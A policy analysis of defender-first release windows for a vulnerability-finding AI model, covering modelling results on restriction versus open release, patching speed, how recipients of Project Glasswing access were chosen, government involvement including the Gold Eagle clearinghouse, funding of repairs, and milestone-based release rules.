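The 43.6% in the last column is the share of combinations in which open weights with safeguards came out best, not the probability that it is the right policy. Commey spread the 2,048 combinations evenly over ranges he chose, and he does not claim that each is equally likely. When he narrowed every range, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of cases. When he widened them, it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01 units of welfare, compared with a median margin of 0.227 across all combinations.

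The results support the view that restriction is most valuable when an AI model would enable many new attackers and capable attackers can't easily replace it. Controlled access was the best option in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest quarter. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter where attackers switched to substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they switched fastest.

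The assumed benefits of open release mattered at least as much. Controlled access dropped from 31.5% to 6.5% as those benefits grew. Someone who thinks open models are very good for privacy and competition will therefore tend to find that Commey's model supports open release, whatever they believe about hackers. This means people who agree about security can still reach different conclusions about release.

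The two studies also point to opposite mistakes that a developer might make, depending on how it earns its money. Landolt and colleagues worry that a lab, because it bears the cost of delay itself, will choose a window that is too short for society. Commey points out that a lab may profit from restriction, through subscriptions and dependent customers, and so keep a model closed for too long. He adds that a company can also publish weights too readily, to win users or undercut a rival, if other people bear the harm from misuse.

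### Another month, or faster patching

A developer can also use the models to compare the gain from one more month of restriction with the gain from making defenders faster. In the game, another month adds very little once the window has reached its best length. If a 24-round window is better than a 28-round one, the four extra rounds must reduce the harm to the defender by less than the 0.2 units the lab loses over those rounds. A unit is the harm from a week of attacks on software that nobody has patched, so the extra rounds prevent less harm than a day and a half of such attacks would cause.

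Faster repair reduces exposure more. With the average times above, a long window leaves 3.1 weeks of full exposure for a single flaw. Doubling the success rate for testing patches cuts this to 2.1 weeks, and halving the installation time cuts it to 1.0. The sensitivity analysis left out installation speed, so its finding that testing and writing patches matter most applies only to the skills that AI supplies.

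A very fast vendor could almost do without the window. If it wrote the patch in one week and tested it in the next, public release would leave 3.7 weeks of exposure, not much more than a defender working at the usual pace would face with the window. Most volunteers can't work that fast, and a vendor with many flaws to fix would also struggle to.

Commey's formula gives a similar answer for windows of about half a year.

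| Change | Chance of a head start, s = 0.95 | Chance of a head start, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month window, deployment in 4.8 months on average | 60% | 43% |
| One more month of restriction | 63% | 44% |
| Deployment one month faster instead | 67% | 49% |

When the window is short, extending it helps more than speeding up deployment. With slow substitution, a one-month window gives an 18% chance of a head start. A second month raises this to 32%, while speeding up deployment by a month raises it to 22%. The extra month helps early on because even quick defenders need time. After half a year, most defenders who were going to act soon have done so, and another month helps only if the rest speed up and attackers still have no substitute. If a substitute arrives after exactly five months, extending a six-month window has no effect.

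Neither study includes an estimate of what faster patching would cost. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values for the cost of delay and reported their main results at one of them, while Commey assumed a value. If deploying patches a month sooner costs ten times as much as restricting the model for another month, the developer might still choose the restriction. The comparison does show that a programme that has already run for several months should seek money to pay testers and installers before it asks for more time.

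Both studies also assume that defenders work at the same speed however long the window lasts. This is doubtful, because Arora and colleagues showed that vendors may take longer when they have more time. If the promise of a seventh month led defenders to take 5.2 months on average instead of 4.8, or about 12 days longer, the chance of a head start with slow substitution would return to 60%, the same as before the extension. With fast substitution, it would fall to about 42%, slightly lower than before the extension.

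## Who chooses the recipients and who pays for the patching

A developer that would rather speed up repairs than restrict its model for another month must decide whose repairs to speed up. Model access, money and skilled people are scarce, and there is no agreed list of critical software. Anthropic made these choices itself for Project Glasswing. The US government has since tried to influence them and has set up a clearinghouse that collects and ranks software flaws.

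### Which software comes first

A vendor might deserve priority because many people depend on its software, because a failure would be severe, because it can patch quickly, or because nobody else is helping it.

| | Browser maker | Two-person library | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who depend on it | Hundreds of millions | Perhaps as many, through other companies' products | Its own customers |
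| Harm from an attack | Stolen passwords and files | Anything from lost mail to a dead hospital scanner | No safe water |
| Speed of repair | Days or weeks, including delivery | Weeks for the patch, months for the products that contain it | Waits for suppliers, then for a planned shutdown |
| Other help | Its own security team | Very little | Suppliers, perhaps a regulator |

Vendors that patch quickly often need less help, since they can usually pay for the work already. One way to weigh both speed and need is to estimate how many more people the help would protect. In an invented example, help raises the share of a browser's billion users who get fixes in time from 90% to 92%, which protects 20 million more people. For a software library that reaches 100 million people, help raises the share from 10% to 25%, which protects 15 million more. For a utility that serves a million people, help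 raises the chance that it installs the fixes in time from 20% to 60%, which protects 400,000 more people on average.

The utility ranks last by a wide margin unless losing safe water is 50 times as bad as losing a password, in which case it ties with the browser. Measurement can't settle how much worse losing safe water is, so whoever picks the recipients has to make a moral judgement as well as a technical one.

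The three also need different kinds of help. The browser maker can use model access immediately. The volunteers mostly need an experienced engineer to check reports and test patches. The utility needs its suppliers to have model access, and it needs a technician to install the patches they ship. A single ranked list would misdirect some help even if everyone agreed on the order.

Vendors also have to rank the flaws in their own queues, and severity alone is a poor guide. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw attacks on about one in 431 flaws disclosed this year, an even smaller share than in Mosk's data. Severity still matters, because half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI at sensitive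 systems. A better ranking would also consider whether attackers can reach the software from the internet and how many machines run it.

### The growth of Project Glasswing

In April Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all headquartered in the United States. They included Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and one bank, JPMorganChase. Most of the 11 could have paid for a large security programme themselves. Choosing them made sense for fixing widely used software quickly, but it was a poor way to reach vendors that nobody else was helping. Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations that got access.

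Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. The countries included Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

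Anthropic chose partners for the new group because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion considers reach and severity but not speed or need. A utility with a million customers would fall far short, while a company that makes pump controllers for hundreds of utilities might qualify. That is reasonable, because only the manufacturer can change the controllers' code. The compression library might also qualify if Anthropic knew how many products contained it, but its two volunteers would then have to meet security requirements that are much easier for a company with an IT department.

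The announcement doesn't list the new partners or give the individual estimates, so an organisation that wasn't chosen can't tell why. Stenberg had already complained about the open-source projects left out in April. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly due to get access in June but was apparently still negotiating the terms, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

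Anthropic conceded that 200 organisations were far too few. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. The October verification programme, which takes applications, suits that many users much better than invitations do.

### Governments as customers and gatekeepers

The US government was seeking more access to Mythos Preview for itself when the White House met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to about 120. Its reasons were computing capacity and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

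Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and said it was still discussing additional parties with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The security concern was legitimate, since any new recipient could leak, but a government that wants to use a scarce model also has a selfish reason to keep other users out.

In June Anthropic added about twice as many organisations as the White House had opposed adding. It said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks beforehand, but did not say whether the government had dropped its opposition.

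On the day of that expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order prohibits mandatory licensing of AI models and tells agencies to negotiate voluntary access to the most capable ones before release, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Ten days later the government showed it could stop a model without licensing. It issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, which caused June's outage of almost three weeks.

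Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had just lost its newest products, so it was hardly a neutral judge of the evidence. Its point about process is still sound, because defenders abroad can't make plans that depend on a model if a single letter can end their access to it.

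The directive also made nationality a criterion for access, alongside reach and need. A European hospital's supplier could meet every technical condition and still lose access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. The government and Anthropic now jointly review applications for the company's fullest tier.

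The UK has influenced releases mainly by testing models. Its AI Security Institute was among the groups that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The EU and several allied governments have sought access through partnerships. By late June, OpenAI had trusted-access arrangements with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

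The EU has more power over vendors than over American AI developers. Since September, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting (Help Net Security, *Week in review*, 2026). This pushes vendors to deal with the flaws they know about, but it doesn't give them access to a better model for finding flaws.

### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its tasks under the order, which are to coordinate scanning so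 that organisations don't duplicate each other's work, validate the flaws they find, and prioritise repairs and patch distribution.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan was to let anyone report a flaw through VINCE, a platform the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle's software helps CISA check the reports and remove duplicates. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. If twelve people find the same flaw in the compression library, the volunteers might then hear about it only once. That would help a great deal, and Gold Eagle focuses heavily on open-source software, but people can still write to the volunteers directly.

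Officials have been much vaguer about how Gold Eagle ranks flaws. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes the aim as gathering context about each flaw before deciding what to patch first, but doesn't explain whether a bank's flaw would rank above a water company's. The National Law Review article points to signs of an early emphasis on finance, which would be unsurprising because the Treasury runs Gold Eagle.

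Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the data, and a central store of unpatched flaws would be a very attractive target. Participation is voluntary, and the main legal protections for companies that share information about flaws were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them.

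There is little evidence of results so far. Commey notes that the launch announcement gave no figures for repair times or harm prevented, and CISA's later description covers only how reports come in. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts think the government's promises are overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems about right, since a prioritised list mainly helps vendors that have engineers to write the patches.

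### Credits and salaries

Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits, 25 times the $4 million it donated. Of that $4 million, it gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so the $100 million in credits would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year (an assumed figure), the $4 million in donations would pay for 20 engineers for one year. In November, maintainers had 4,458 reports from Anthropic without a known patch. If each report took an engineer a week, clearing the backlog would take about 100 years of work and cost roughly $20 million, which is five times the donations and a fifth of the credits. Many of those reports won't need a patch, so the true cost may be much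 lower.

Credits can also pay for part of the repair. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. But someone has to review the results, and even large companies are short of time for this. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of the security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or postpone findings without fully verifying them.

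Credits probably cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash, because it values them at its own prices, which presumably exceed the cost of running the model. Credits may also bring in customers, which paying a maintainer's salary does not. A partner that has built its work around Mythos Preview may keep using it after the credits run out, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

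Anthropic has since put more emphasis on repair. In May, it announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process and triage reports. In June, it said it would steadily move its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches deployed. Neither announcement includes a budget.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays security researchers to check findings and test patches for maintainers. Participating projects also get ChatGPT Pro, credits and conditional access to Codex Security. OpenAI didn't publish a budget in June either, so outsiders can't compare the two companies' spending. Paying researchers is still the better use of the same money for most volunteer projects, because it adds the skilled labour they lack.

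None of this pays the hospital technician who installs the patches. AI developers have little commercial reason to pay for that work, so governments are the more likely source of money. Gold Eagle has not provided any so far, and the White House said the clearinghouse would use existing federal authorities and resources.

### What developers gain

Commey writes a developer's payoff as π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm from its release policy and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears, for example through lawsuits. Suppose a developer would earn 10 and cause harm of 40 by restricting a model, or earn 15 and cause harm of 60 by releasing it. If it bears a tenth of the harm, its payoff is 6 from restriction and 9 from release, so it will release the model, even though this adds only 5 to its profit and 20 to the total harm. It would have to bear more than a quarter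 of the harm for restriction to have the higher payoff.

The same developer could just as easily make the opposite mistake. It would restrict access for too long if restriction were more profitable but did more harm by shutting out useful defenders.

Anthropic has the commercial reasons to restrict access that Commey describes, and its large partners also benefit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft got early access to Mythos Preview for their own security work, and they also sell access to it through their cloud services. A smaller competitor without access gets neither benefit.

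Anthropic says it restricts access because releasing a Mythos-class model without stronger safeguards would make it far cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Its behaviour gives this some support. It went without public sales of a Mythos-class model for about nine weeks, then released Fable 5 once it thought the filters were good enough. That release is hard to explain if Anthropic wanted to keep the capability scarce, though a wish for revenue would easily explain it.

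OpenAI argues that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and wide access also brings it more customers. But it reserves its most permissive cyber models for vetted users, so it too gives up some sales for safety, or at least to avoid blame for an attack.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. Such a body could choose recipients without a commercial interest in selling the model. It would probably still depend on the large companies for money and expertise, and would need rules to stop them from putting their own software first.

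### Release tied to milestones

Commey proposes tying the end of a defender-first window to concrete milestones, including tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source code that other software depends on, and support for organisations that could not ship a fix alone. Milestones give the developer a reason to pay for the slow steps, because it can't sell the model widely until someone completes them, whereas a fixed date arrives whether or not anyone has patched.

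Some milestones are much easier to check than others. A developer can ask vendors for tested patches, but it shouldn't accept closed reports instead, because many security teams close findings they haven't verified. To measure coverage of open-source dependencies, it needs to know which products contain the compression library, which even the volunteers who maintain it don't know. Nobody can track whether every hospital has installed a fix the way a browser maker can track installation among its users.

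Companies also install patches too slowly for installation to be a strict condition of wider release. According to an ENISA assessment reported by Help Net Security, 45% of the surveyed EU companies that manage IT services needed over three months to install critical fixes on critical systems. A developer that waited for 90% of such companies to install the fixes would wait well over three months. If Mythos Preview had been held back that long, GLM-5.3 might have been released first.

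Milestones could let slow vendors hold up everyone else. If 200 partners each have an independent 95% chance of finishing their patches within six months, the chance that all of them finish is about 1 in 28,500. If the rule requires only 90% of them to finish, the chance of meeting it is over 99%. But the slowest tenth may include the only maintainers of something important, so the developer would have to name a few projects that it will wait for regardless, and pay for extra help on them.

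Some partner vendors might also delay their patches on purpose, because under a pure milestone rule this would prolong their advantage over competitors who lack the model. Work by Arora and colleagues on disclosure deadlines suggests adding a final date. The developer would widen access when partners reached the milestone or on that date, whichever came first. Someone other than the developer should confirm the milestone, because a developer eager to sell the model has a reason to declare it met.

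A final date for releasing the model becomes a problem if it arrives while most hospitals are still unpatched and attackers have no substitute. Release would expose patients who had no part in the delay, but extending the window would reward the vendors that caused it. The developer could instead open the model to every defender who passes verification and keep it from the public for longer, so that excluded maintainers no longer have to wait for the slowest vendor.

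Commey also proposes that developers reconsider a release decision when new foreign model weights appear, when running costs fall sharply, when users remove a model's safeguards, or when defenders fail to deploy promised fixes. The release of GLM-5.3 in August would have triggered such a review. Attackers could by then download a model close to Mythos Preview, so an unmet milestone would have been a weak reason to keep Mythos Preview from maintainers.
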